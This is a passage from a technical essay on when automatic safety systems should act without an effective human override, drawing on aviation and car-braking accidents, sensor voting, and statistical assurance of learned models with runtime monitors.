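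If every such error in cruise led to a fatal crash, the system could therefore cause up to as many fatal accidents as already happen. Suppose that ground collisions account for a fifth of those accidents and that the system prevents all of them. Pilots would then have to correct about 80% of the dangerous errors for the system to prevent as many fatal accidents as it causes. LeClair and colleagues expect pilots to do this well in clear daylight, but in cloud pilots would have to check other instruments first. So r, the chance that a pilot corrects an error, is lower in cloud, where pilots are also more likely to need the system.

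Their trial flights lasted 61.3 hours in total. Even if the system had never acted unnecessarily in that time, the true rate of unnecessary actions could still have been as high as once in 20 hours, whereas their goal for cruising flight is once in 1,000 hours. They recognise that flight tests can't show whether the system meets this goal, and propose running many simulations under randomly varied conditions.

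### Emergency braking in cars

Automatic emergency braking in cars uses radar, cameras or both to detect a likely collision. UN Regulation No. 152, which many countries apply to cars and vans, requires a warning at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking begins, unless the danger appears too late for that. The brakes must then slow the car at a rate of at least 5 metres per second squared.

The warning gives the driver 0.8 seconds to brake or steer, which is too short for most people to judge whether the machine is right. Any veto at this stage is therefore formally level 6 but closer to level 7 in practice.

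UN and US rules restrict different powers:

| Driver's power | UN Regulation No. 152 | US standard, as issued in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupt the braking | Carmaker must provide a way | No equivalent requirement |
| Switch the function off | Carmaker may allow it, with conditions | Carmaker may not fit a control just for this, with an exception for police vehicles |

Under the UN regulation, the driver can interrupt automatic braking with an action that shows awareness of the danger, such as pressing the accelerator to the floor or using the indicator. If the car has an off switch, turning the system off must take at least two deliberate actions and must not be possible above 10 km/h. The system must turn back on at the next start.

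The US standard for automatic emergency braking focuses on the car's performance. By September 2029, cars must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 miles an hour. The standard allows controls with another purpose, such as a towing mode, to turn the braking off as a side effect. It also tests for false braking, for example by driving the car over a steel plate in the road, and allows no more than 0.25 g of extra deceleration. Passing these tests rules out a few known mistakes but does not show how often the car would brake falsely on ordinary roads.

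The weakness of the UN's choice of overriding action is that a driver who floors the accelerator may be trying to escape a false braking or may have mistaken the accelerator for the brake. If the driver has confused the pedals, the override harmfully cancels the braking. In 2024 the UN's vehicle regulators adopted a separate regulation on pedal errors, which covers cars that start from rest with an obstacle close ahead. This regulation comes closer to the hard protection that Inagaki considered acceptable in a car park.

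Evidence from real crashes supports letting the machine start the braking. Jessica Cicchino (2017), a researcher at the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without these systems. Cars with only a warning struck the vehicle ahead 27% less often, and cars with a warning and automatic braking did so 50% less often. The warning alone achieved about half the benefit of the combination, less than the 70% assumed for drivers' responses in the earlier example. The comparison is imperfect because different models had different systems and may have attracted different drivers.

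These results suggest that emergency braking meets the condition for letting the machine decide first. They provide little evidence about the override, which probably has little effect on the number of crashes because the braking is so short. It may still be sensible to keep the override, because a driver sometimes has a reason to accelerate or swerve that the car cannot detect. This is an inference from the model, and neither regulation includes such a calculation.

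### Emergency autoland

An emergency autoland system lands an aircraft when the pilot cannot. On light aircraft with Garmin's version, a passenger can start the system by pressing a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot stops responding. It chooses an airport, taking account of weather, fuel and runway length. It also reports its actions to air traffic control, lands the aircraft and brings it to a stop. A pilot who recovers can disconnect the system and take over.

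The pilot's silence is good evidence of incapacitation here because the system has time to prompt the pilot, wait and prompt again, and a pilot who is well needs only to respond. Just before V1, a machine has no time for these checks.

If the pilot is unconscious and nobody else on board can fly, the aircraft will almost certainly crash without the machine. A system that failed in one landing out of ten would still be far better, so it clearly meets the simple condition. LeClair and colleagues similarly note that, in certification, regulators accepted less duplication of equipment in these systems than they would for normal flight, because the outcome without intervention would probably be catastrophic.

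Training material from the Royal Australian Air Force cites a real emergency that an autonomous landing system handled safely after cabin pressurisation failed. The description matches a flight in Colorado in December 2025, when Garmin's system landed a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots aboard. The aircraft's operator said that both pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, but left the system on because the weather and mountains complicated the situation. Low cabin pressure can quickly impair a pilot's judgement, so the designers had good reason to make the system start before anyone passed out. The pilots could disconnect it, which made an unnecessary start much less dangerous.

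### Why pilots still decide on takeoff

As of late 2026, no airliner in service is known to abort a takeoff automatically. Automation helps pilots before and after they decide whether to abort.

An airliner with automatic brakes set for takeoff applies full braking once the pilot closes the throttles. On a Boeing 737 this happens above about 90 knots. The system removes part of the pilot's response time, but the pilot still decides whether to stop and can override the system with the brake pedals.

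Some aircraft also respond to an engine failure by automatically increasing the thrust of the remaining engine. US certification rules require that pilots can change the thrust manually and switch the automatic function off. The extra thrust helps if the pilot continues the takeoff, and the pilot can still close the throttles to stop. The system can therefore act immediately without deciding whether the aircraft should take off.

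Monitoring systems look for mistakes that an engine alert would miss. Airbus offers functions that check the speeds and settings the crew has entered, and whether the aircraft is on the right runway. On the A350, another function compares the actual acceleration with the expected one. It alerts the crew if the aircraft is gaining speed too slowly, and the pilots decide what to do.

In 2017 a Boeing 737 took off from Belfast with far too little thrust because the crew had entered the wrong air temperature. Neither engine had failed, but the aircraft struck a light beyond the end of the runway. British investigators recommended that the European and US regulators develop standards for systems that warn crews of slow acceleration, rather than systems that stop the aircraft automatically.

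Other manufacturers have automated takeoff but not the decision whether to abandon it after an alert, which is a different problem from flying the aircraft accurately. In 2020 an Airbus A350 test aircraft took off automatically, using cameras to follow the runway. In 2024 Embraer announced an automatic takeoff function for its E2 airliners that raises the nose at the right moment and flies the first part of the climb.

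Rough numbers, assumed here for illustration, help explain the case for leaving the choice with pilots. Suppose an engine fails in one takeoff in 100,000, a tenth of those failures happen in the last four seconds before V1, and 30% of pilots then brake too late and overrun. That gives three overruns in 10 million takeoffs. An automatic system that prevented all three but sometimes misjudged the speed and braked after V1 would help only if it made that mistake fewer than three times in 10 million takeoffs. To demonstrate such a rate at 95% confidence from experience alone, an airline would need about 10 million takeoffs without such a mistake.

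LeClair and colleagues similarly conclude from the Boeing 737 MAX that a designer must count both the accidents a safety system prevents and those it could cause in otherwise safe flights. Almost every takeoff would be safe without such a system. The F-16 system can reduce its errors by doing nothing in unclear cases, and the aircraft usually flies on unharmed. An automatic abort system could do the same, but it would then miss some of the failures just before V1 that it was installed to catch.

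An automatic abort system would also have to detect more kinds of danger than Auto GCAS, which looks only for an impending collision with the ground and has the ground's position on its map. An airliner may have no sensor for a jammed control or a damaged wing. A manufacturer that followed Inagaki's result and let the machine decide how to respond to engine-failure alerts just before V1 would need to show that these other cases could be left to the pilot.

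## How automatic decisions without an effective override go wrong

Accident reports are a good source on how automatic decisions fail because investigators often reconstruct events second by second. In some accidents the machine acts wrongly and the crew cannot stop it in time, while in others people overrule a correct action. The override condition accounts for these dangers with q, the chance that the machine's action is wrong, and s, the chance that the operator cancels a correct one.

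### Warsaw, 1993: locked spoilers and reversers

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the end of the runway. One of the pilots and a passenger died. The crew were flying about 20 knots faster than normal because they had been warned of wind shear (sudden changes in the wind), and they did not allow for a strong tailwind.

An A320 slows down after landing with wheel brakes, reverse thrust and ground spoilers, wing panels that reduce lift and press the wheels onto the runway. Using spoilers or reverse thrust in flight could cause a crash, so the computers kept both locked until the aircraft seemed to be on the ground. The spoilers unlocked only if each main landing-gear leg carried at least 6,300 kg or the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. Reverse thrust unlocked only if both legs carried that load.

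The pilot banked right to counter a crosswind, so the right wheels touched first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The left wheels came down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. During those nine seconds, the pilots tried the brakes and selected full reverse, but the spoilers and reversers stayed locked and the crew could not release them. The wheel brakes, which depended on the wheels spinning fast enough, began to work about four seconds after the left wheels touched. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment.

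The sensors correctly detected too little weight on the left leg, but the logic wrongly classified the aircraft as still flying because of it.

After the left wheels touched, the aircraft slowed by an average of about 1.9 metres per second every second. By a rough calculation, if it had slowed at that rate from the first touchdown, it would have stopped about 40 metres before the end of the runway. If the locks had released when the pilots selected full reverse, four seconds after the first touchdown, it would still have run off, but at about 49 knots and with less than half the energy it actually had. Both estimates are optimistic, because wheels brake poorly with little weight on them.

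An override would therefore have helped. The pilots already knew they wanted to stop, so they would have needed no time to diagnose anything. A better option was to abandon the landing and climb away, which the Polish investigators considered justified and still possible. The investigators named the crew's decisions as the cause of the accident and the design of the braking systems as a contributing factor.

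### Qantas Flight 72, 2008: a dive lasting seconds

On 7 October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet near Western Australia when its flight control computers suddenly pushed the nose down. The dive threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. It injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report *In-flight upset* (2011).

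The A330 has three units that measure its angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. If this angle becomes too large, the wings stall and lose lift. One unit began to send brief false values, or spikes, labelled as valid. The other two worked normally throughout the flight.

The computers normally used the average of units 1 and 2. If either differed sharply from the other two units, they used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds instead. This dealt with almost any false reading, but when a second spike came 1.2 seconds after the first, the computers accepted the false angle and pitched the aircraft down.

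The command lasted less than two seconds, and the aircraft lost 650 feet. No crew could have recognised the command as false and cancelled it before people hit the ceiling. The pilots had received numerous warnings in the two minutes before the dive, but most were spurious, and the manufacturers had never foreseen this failure. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later. The pilots returned the aircraft to its altitude, diverted to the nearest suitable airfield and landed 50 minutes after the first dive. Their ability to recover the aircraft was therefore valuable over the following hour, even though they could not have prevented the first dive.

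### The Boeing 737 MAX: an override that crews did not find or could not use

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX could override MCAS, the automatic system that caused the crashes, in two ways. MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It acted when a sensor showed a high angle of attack while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up. The pilots could move the stabiliser back with a switch on the control column, but this interrupted MCAS for only a few seconds. They could also disconnect the stabiliser's motor with two cutout switches, but they then had to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel.

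Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The Indonesian investigation, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), found that the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right one. According to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*, the investigators counted MCAS's reliance on a single sensor among nine contributing factors.

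MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times in about six and a half minutes. The captain repeatedly moved the stabiliser back, usually within about seven seconds, and kept the aircraft under control. He then handed over to the first officer without mentioning the corrections. The first officer pressed the trim switch too briefly, and in less than 50 seconds the stabiliser setting fell from 5.4 units to 0.3. He pulled back on the column with up to 103 pounds of force, but the aircraft hit the water about a minute after the handover.

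The cutout switches would have worked at any point before that final minute, but the pilots first had to realise that the stabiliser was the problem. The left control column was shaking to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. The first officer therefore spent several minutes finding and reading a checklist for unreliable airspeed. After the crew reported a flight control problem, a controller gave them eight heading changes. The aircraft's manuals did not mention MCAS. A message that the two sensors disagreed should have appeared, but the software showed it only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not chosen.

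Boeing had followed US guidance in assuming that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. The captain reacted to most of the nose-down movements within a few seconds, but neither pilot disabled the system in six and a half minutes. A designer who measured only the time to a first reaction would have counted this as a success, so F, the probability of responding in time, has to refer to the action that ends the danger.

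On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault and survived. A third pilot in the cockpit told them that the aircraft was diving. The captain turned off the stabiliser motor with the cutout switches, later turned it back on, saw the nose drop again and turned it off for good. The crew flew on to Jakarta, adjusting the stabiliser by hand.

In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. Boeing had by then told airlines how to counter MCAS, and Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that the Ethiopian investigators concluded the pilots knew of these instructions. CAPA reports that MCAS moved the nose down four times. According to The Independent, the crew used the cutout switches correctly but could not move the stabiliser by hand because the aircraft was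 flying too fast. They restored the power to use the electric switches, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Aviation Week adds that the engines had remained at takeoff thrust. The override therefore worked only below a certain speed, which the emergency had helped cause the aircraft to exceed.

Investigators still disagree about the crew's part in the accident. The Ethiopian final report names MCAS as the single probable cause, according to Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*. The American and French investigators, NTSB and BEA (2023), accept the finding about MCAS but say the report analysed the crew's performance too little. BEA is mainly concerned with the period between the sensor's failure and MCAS's first action. The disagreement affects any estimate of r, the chance that operators correct a wrong action in time. If better-trained crews would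 have kept the speed down, the hand wheel might have worked for them, and r would be higher than this crash suggests.

### When people overruled correct automation

At Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators had more time than any of these pilots. After the reactor shut down, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the controls had sent the signal to close it. About two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure automatically started the emergency cooling pumps.

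The operators were watching the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the reactor's pressure. The level was rising because water was boiling in other parts of the system and pushing it up, but the operators concluded that the system held too much water. Within about three minutes of the pumps starting, they shut one down and cut back the flow from the other. About half of the reactor's core melted.

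The pumps had responded to the pressure, which was a better guide to the danger than the water level. More time would not have helped the operators much, because they misunderstood the reactor's condition for more than two hours. But permanently banning them from stopping the pumps would have caused other problems, since pumps that start on a false signal can overfill the system. Afterwards, the US regulator told operators to keep emergency cooling running until the instruments showed that the water was safely below its boiling point. This rule lets operators override the system only when doing so is likely to be right.

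In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller, who was working alone, had told one crew to descend. A few seconds later TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on both aircraft, told that crew to climb and the other to descend. The controller did not know what TCAS had advised. The first crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended, and all 71 people on board died.

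Inagaki puts the warning time for such advice at 15 to 35 seconds and says pilots should respond within five. The first crew therefore had a few seconds to choose between an instruction from a person with authority over their route and one from a machine with more recent information. The international rules of the time did not make it clear enough which they should obey. The rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller disagrees. This change should reduce s while leaving the pilots in control, and it costs much less than a new automatic system.

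### Why accident reports cannot supply the rates

The Warsaw, Qantas and 737 MAX accidents show that q is above zero for these machines, and that r can be low even when an override exists. Three Mile Island and Überlingen show that s is above zero. These accidents do not show which problem is larger, because that depends mostly on events that never become accidents.

Two fleets with the same automatic system can have identical accident records even if the override is very valuable in one and harmful in the other. For example, in each fleet, wrong automatic actions might cause five accidents, and pilots wrongly cancelling automatic actions might cause another five. Pilots in the first fleet might also correct 500 wrong actions that would otherwise have caused accidents, while pilots in the second correct none.

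The Lion Air flight before the crash shows how easily a successful correction can go unrecorded. The captain noted the disagreeing instruments in the aircraft's log but left out the stabiliser problem and the use of the cutout switches. KNKT says the flight met the definition of a serious incident and should have been investigated. If the next crew had also recovered, a researcher searching the accident record for examples of r would probably have found neither flight.

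Even a complete record may contain too few cases to estimate r reliably. Three crews are known to have faced a false MCAS activation in service, and one recovered. The observed recovery rate, r, is therefore 33%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 91%. The surviving crew was also unrepresentative because a third pilot was in the cockpit.

For the A330, the ATSB found one such dive in more than 28 million flight hours. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be from about one in 5 million hours to one in a billion. To calculate q from this rate, Airbus would also need to know how often the computers had correctly prevented a stall. Manufacturers redesign a system after an accident, as Airbus did with this software, so an old rate may not apply to the new version.

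### False emergency braking in cars

Millions of cars have automatic emergency braking, so there should be better figures for cars. In 2022 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, began to investigate 1.7 million Hondas after receiving 278 complaints that they had braked with nothing in the way. A few of the complaints described collisions. In 2024 NHTSA extended the investigation to about 3 million cars. Honda suggested that some drivers had not understood the system's limits.

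The first set of complaints comes to about one for every 6,100 cars, but this is a poor estimate of how often the cars braked falsely. Most drivers whose cars briefly brake falsely probably never report it, and some drivers may report a correct braking because they did not see the hazard. To find q, an investigator would also need the number of times the same cars braked correctly, which drivers have little reason to report.

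A software change can also alter q across a whole fleet in a day. In 2021 Tesla recalled about 11,700 cars after an update caused false collision warnings and unexpected emergency braking. Any earlier figure for q would have been wrong for those cars after the update.

A carmaker could get much better evidence by having its cars record every activation, with a few seconds of camera footage and the driver's use of the pedals. Reviewers could then judge whether the braking was necessary and whether the driver cancelled it, which would give estimates of q, r and s from the same data. They would still disagree about some borderline cases, because nobody can be certain that a car would have crashed without braking.

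### Independent sensors and voting

The usual remedy for a false sensor reading is to add sensors and let them vote. Engineers call each complete chain from a sensor to a decision a channel. Suppose that each channel gives a false trip (a false signal to act) in 1% of safe cases, and that the machine acts when at least two of three channels agree. If the channels fail independently, the chance of a false action is

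3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.0003

or about 0.03%.

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's false trips come from a cause that affects all three at once, such as a power surge or a shared software error. These trips happen in 0.05% of cases, and voting cannot stop them. Each channel also has a 0.95% chance of an independent false trip, and at least two of these coincide in about 0.027% of cases. The system's total false-trip rate is therefore about 0.08%, and shared causes account for about two thirds of it.

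The table compares this with other voting rules, assuming that each channel also misses 1% of real dangers and that shared causes account for the same proportion of misses as of false trips.

| Rule for acting | False actions, independent | Misses, independent | False actions, 5% shared | Misses, 5% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two | 1.99% | 0.01% | 1.94% | 0.06% |
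| Both of two | 0.01% | 1.99% | 0.06% | 1.94% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.08% | 0.08% |

With two channels, a designer must choose between few misses and few false actions, but a third channel allows both. Adding more identical channels gains little, because the shared 0.05% remains. A different kind of sensor would help more.

Several sensors can fail together from a cause that a designer is unlikely to foresee. In November 2008, water froze inside two of the three angle-of-attack sensors of an A320 on a test flight near Perpignan, France. Both stuck at similar angles, so the flight computers rejected the third sensor's reading, which was correct. When the crew slowed the aircraft to test its stall protection, the protection did not work, and all seven people on board died.

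On Qantas Flight 72, by contrast, two of the three units were right, but the software still acted on the third. If the true angle is 2 degrees and unit 1 shows 50, the average of units 1 and 2 is 26 degrees, but the middle value of all three is 2. A rule that always took the middle value would have rejected spikes from a single faulty unit, whatever their timing. At Perpignan, the same rule would have chosen one of the frozen sensors. A designer therefore has to test the voting rule as well as the sensors, and include faults that come and go.

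The 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, and MCAS could have compared them. Comparing two sensors can show that they disagree but not which one is right, so the designer must decide what the system does when they disagree. In Boeing's revised software, MCAS does not act in that case, which is suitable because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. A system that had to act in an emergency could not stop working at every disagreement, so it would need a third sensor.

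### Self-checks and limits on what the machine can do

Many machines also test themselves, but a self-test finds only the faults that its designers thought of. The A330's faulty unit had built-in tests that could detect almost every potential failure, but according to ATSB, none of them checked for the kind of error that occurred in the angle-of-attack data. The unit had probably labelled the value of one quantity as another, so the numbers looked plausible but were wrong. The manufacturer has since improved the tests. ATSB could not determine what triggered the fault, so the improved tests can make it easier to detect but can't prevent it.

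KNKT reports that the Lion Air flight recorder already showed the difference of about 21 degrees between the sensors during the takeoff run. An automatic comparison of the sensors could have blocked MCAS minutes before it first acted. The missing warning was meant to report such a difference, but Boeing had discovered that it did not work on some aircraft, decided that this was not a safety problem, and put off fixing it until the next software update.

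Bainbridge (1983) points out in *Ironies of Automation* that people cannot watch for rare faults for long, so plants use automatic alarms, and then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. She also warns that automatic control can hide a developing fault by correcting for it until it is too large to correct. She advises that "automatic systems should fail obviously". The A330's unit did not fail obviously, because it labelled false values as valid.

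A designer who cannot prevent every wrong action can still limit the damage by restricting how large an action is, how long it lasts or how often it repeats. The original MCAS had no effective limit on repetition, since it could start again each time the pilots moved the stabiliser back. The revised version acts only once each time the sensors show a high angle of attack, and it cannot move the stabiliser too far for the pilots to hold the nose up with the control column. The crew can then keep flying the aircraft even before they know what is wrong.

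Limiting the force of an automatic action weakens correct actions as well as mistaken ones. The F-16's ground collision avoidance system pulls up at 5 g. If its designers had limited it to 1.5 g, a false recovery would have been harmless, but many correct ones would have been too weak to prevent a crash. Even a short action can do serious damage, as the two-second command on Qantas Flight 72 did.

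Designers can limit a lock in the same way. The A320's computers could have released the spoilers and reversers once one leg carried weight and the pilots had held the levers in full reverse for a second. At Warsaw, that would have released them about four seconds sooner. Designers would have to weigh this against landings in which the aircraft bounces back into the air with the levers already in reverse.

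### Recovery from events nobody foresaw

All of these remedies deal mainly with failures that someone has imagined. Inagaki writes that the most obvious reason to keep people in automated systems is that no one can foresee every event. He borrows a phrase from Rasmussen and Goodstein to say that operators are there to finish designing the system by adapting it to situations its designers did not anticipate. Removing the operator's power to intervene therefore removes a way to recover from such situations, and no calculation based on known faults includes the value of that recovery.

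The override condition can also include the rate of wrong actions caused by faults that the analysis missed. Suppose an analysis of known faults puts the rate of wrong automatic actions, q, at 0.1%. Operators correct 30% of wrong actions and cancel 0.1% of correct ones, and a wrong action causes the same loss as a wrong cancellation. Over 100,000 actions, the override would correct 30 errors and cause about 100 wrong cancellations, so the designer should remove it. But if unforeseen faults made another 0.5% of the actions wrong, and operators also corrected 30% of those, the override would correct 180 errors and the designer should keep it. The override breaks even when unforeseen faults make about 0.23% of actions wrong. Nobody can measure the actual rate in advance, but a manufacturer can check how many of the faults in its earlier systems the original analysis missed.

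This argument assumes that the operator has time to correct the error. If operators could correct only 5% of unforeseen errors in the seconds available, the break-even rate would rise to about 1.4%. Unfamiliar faults also take longer to diagnose than familiar ones, so operators will usually correct the smallest share of errors in the events that justify keeping them. Bainbridge points out that a person who has to act quickly can use only minimal information. Operators who control a plant manually may come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing.

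She accepts that failures which develop within a few seconds, as in a pressurised-water reactor, need a reliable automatic response. For somewhat slower failures, operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they can carry them out without thinking. If a process can run safely for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, the operator can shut it down manually.

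Keeping an operator who can handle unforeseen events is also expensive. Skills fade without use, and an operator who has only watched a machine for years may be poorly prepared to take over from it. Bainbridge thinks the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training because their operators rarely have to intervene. Trainers cannot simulate a fault that nobody has imagined, so she recommends teaching general strategies rather than specific responses.

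When a failure happens too fast for people to respond and no reliable automatic response exists, neither keeping nor removing the override will make the system safe. Bainbridge says nobody should build such a process if the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

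## Estimating the risk when the decision-maker is a learned model

To judge whether an automatic response is reliable enough, a designer needs L_M, the machine's expected loss, and q, the chance that its action is wrong. Engineers could read the rule that released the A320's spoilers and work out on which landings it would give the wrong result. A learned model has no such rule to read, because its behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers that training on examples has adjusted.

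The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* treats systems that learn their abilities as a new challenge. EASA (2026), the European aviation safety agency, explains that engineers may be unable to describe such a system's behaviour fully by breaking its requirements into smaller ones, as they do for ordinary software. Conventional tests are also less informative. NASA asks for tests that cover 100% of the safety-critical code in software that must act without a crew. But a simple neural network can run almost every line of its code when processing a single image, so full coverage gives very little evidence of how it will treat the next image.

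### Confidence scores, new conditions and clustered errors

Many models give a score with each answer, such as a 0.5% chance that an engine has failed. Training does not guarantee that this score matches the real frequency, so using it as p in the stopping threshold can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose a model gives 10,000 low-speed alerts a score of 0.5%, but 5% of them are true. The threshold in the low-speed example was 1%, so the model would continue every time, for a loss of 500 × 100 = 50,000 units. Stopping every time would have limited the loss to 10,000. A designer can check the scores by grouping past cases by score and counting how many in each group were really dangerous, but this takes a lot of data when danger is rare.

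A model can also meet conditions that were missing from its training data, a problem known as distribution shift. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, give a clear example in a report that the FAA sponsored but has not adopted as policy. They analyse a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after landing. A neural network looks at camera images and estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing. Other researchers had trained several versions on images from a flight simulator, each on about 45,000 images from one time of day or type of weather, and one on all of them together. The table gives the mean squared error of three versions on images kept back for testing:

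| Training images | Afternoon test | Morning test | Overcast test | Night test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon only | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Night only | 71.1 | 69.6 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four conditions | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The afternoon network performed well in the morning and under cloud, but its squared error was 21 times as large at night, so its typical error was between four and five times as large. Daytime tests alone would not have revealed this. Training on all four conditions helped, but the error at night was still at least four times that in any other condition.

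The night results also show that errors cluster in certain conditions. A model that is wrong in one landing out of 1,000 on average might be wrong in one out of ten in fog and almost never in clear weather. On a foggy morning, every aircraft using that model would face the higher risk at the same time. Paul and colleagues' design has three cameras, each with its own network. If all three networks were trained on the same daytime images, all three could be wrong in the dark, and comparing their outputs would not help, just as voting among sensors fails when they share a cause of error.

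### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a model makes an error in a proportion e of cases. The chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on e is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. For a large n, the solution is very close to

e = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show that a model errs less than once in 10,000 cases, a developer therefore needs about 30,000 trials without an error. Each error that does occur makes the test longer:

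| Errors seen | Trials needed for a limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 105,000 |

A model that barely meets the target will probably fail the test. If its true error rate is one in 20,000, it has a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without an error. If the rate is one in 100,000, the chance is 74%. The developer needs either a model that is much better than the claim requires or the budget for a longer test. The developer also has to set the number of allowed errors before testing, since testing until the results look good will overstate the model's reliability.

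False alarms and misses need separate trials. Thirty thousand takeoffs with sound engines can show that a model's false-alarm rate is below one in 10,000, but they can't show how often it misses a failure. Showing that it misses fewer than 1% of failures would take 300 failures. At the earlier example's rate of one engine failure in 100,000 takeoffs, that would require about 30 million ordinary takeoffs, so the developer would have to simulate the failures or cause them deliberately.

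Even the limit on false alarms may be too weak. With a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, only about 9% of the alarms in that example would be true. That is enough to justify stopping at low speed, but perhaps not near V1.

The UK's Military Aviation Authority (2025) says that developers must define performance targets for AI components in their operating context and show that the components meet them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. Testing alone cannot provide enough confidence for the most serious failures. The usual target for a catastrophic failure on an airliner is about one in a billion flight hours, and demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours of testing without an error, by the same formula.

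The result also applies only to the version tested. The FAA (2024) distinguishes "learned" AI, which no longer changes, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in use. A model that keeps learning after its 30,000 trials is no longer the model that was tested. Retraining a learned model also produces an untested version, but the developer can repeat the trials before releasing it.

### When the trials are not representative

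The 3/n formula is valid only if the trials are independent and resemble the cases the model will meet in service. If either condition fails, the true error rate can be far above the calculated limit.

Suppose all 30,000 trials take place by day, but a tenth of real landings happen at night. The trials put an upper limit of one in 10,000 on the daytime error rate but no limit on the night rate. If the model always failed in the dark, its overall error rate would be about 10%, a thousand times the claimed limit. If 3,000 of the 30,000 trials had been at night, the overall limit would be sound, but the limit for night landings alone, which an airline flying mail at night would need, would be only one in 1,000.

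Repeated measurements cause a similar error. The 26,396 test images for the runway networks came from a camera that took one image a second, so they cover just over seven hours of taxiing, and neighbouring images must often be nearly identical. If a developer took 30,000 images from 300 landings, and the network tended to get all the images from a landing right or all of them wrong, the evidence would be closer to 300 trials than to 30,000, and the limit would be about 1%.

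Developers therefore have to specify the conditions the model is meant for and sample from all of them. This is difficult because somebody has to think of the conditions first. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, notes that EASA's approach depends on definitions of these conditions but gives developers no further guidance on writing them. The paper proposes its own framework. According to a document ONR published, tests can miss edge cases in poorly behaved models.

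Conditions can also change after approval. Paul and colleagues list new sensors and recalibration among the changes that could take a network outside its training data. EASA suggests that regulators ask how an operator will detect falling performance and drifting data once a system is in use. This monitoring detects gradual changes, but it may detect a sudden one only after the first wrong decision.

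### Passing uncertain cases to a person

One response is to let the model pass difficult cases to a person. In the simplest version, it does so whenever its confidence score is low. In "learning to defer", developers also train the model on records of people's decisions, so that it hands over the cases a person is likely to handle better and keeps those that both would get wrong.

When time is short, the handover has to meet the simple condition again, this time with the losses for the uncertain cases alone. The model should defer only if

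F × L_H + (1 − F) × L_late < L_M

Suppose the model's expected loss on these cases is 30, twice its usual 15, while L_H is still 5 and L_late is still 100. Deferring is worthwhile if F is above about 74%. With the invented response rates used earlier, 80% of pilots respond in time when four seconds are left, so the model should hand over the decision. With two seconds left, only 50% do, and the expected loss from deferring is 52.5, so the model should decide itself even though it is unsure.

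These figures understate the person's expected loss, because cases where a model is uncertain are often hard for people too. If L_H rose to 20 on those cases, and F fell to 65% because the cases took longer to diagnose, the person's expected loss with four seconds left would be 48. The model also uses time before it defers, so if it takes a second to flag a case as uncertain, a pilot who had four seconds now has three.

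EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and asks whether the person's role is realistic in abnormal conditions as well as normal ones. A designer who uses deferral should specify what the machine does while it waits and what it does if nobody answers. A car could slow gently while it alerts the driver, which would allow more time to respond with little downside. An aircraft just below V1 has no equivalent action, since light braking would use up runway without settling whether to stop or take off.

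### A simple controller that can take over

When a learned model normally controls a system, runtime assurance avoids the need to know the model's exact error rate. Hobbs and colleagues describe it as a combination of a monitor and a backup controller, both small enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. The monitor accepts a command from the model only if the backup will still be able to keep the system safe at the next check.

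Take the earlier car, which is travelling at 30 metres a second towards a stationary lorry. The backup can brake at b = 6 metres per second squared. The monitor checks every τ = 0.5 seconds, and in that time the model might accelerate at up to a = 2 metres per second squared. If the lorry is a distance d away, the monitor lets the model continue as long as

d − (v × τ + ½ × a × τ²) ≥ (v + a × τ)² / (2 × b)

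The left side is the worst-case distance remaining at the next check, and the right side is the distance the car will then need to stop. With these figures, the backup must take over once the lorry is closer than about 95 metres. The car can stop safely at the start, and each accepted command leaves it able to stop at the next check, so the model cannot drive it into the lorry, however often the model is wrong.

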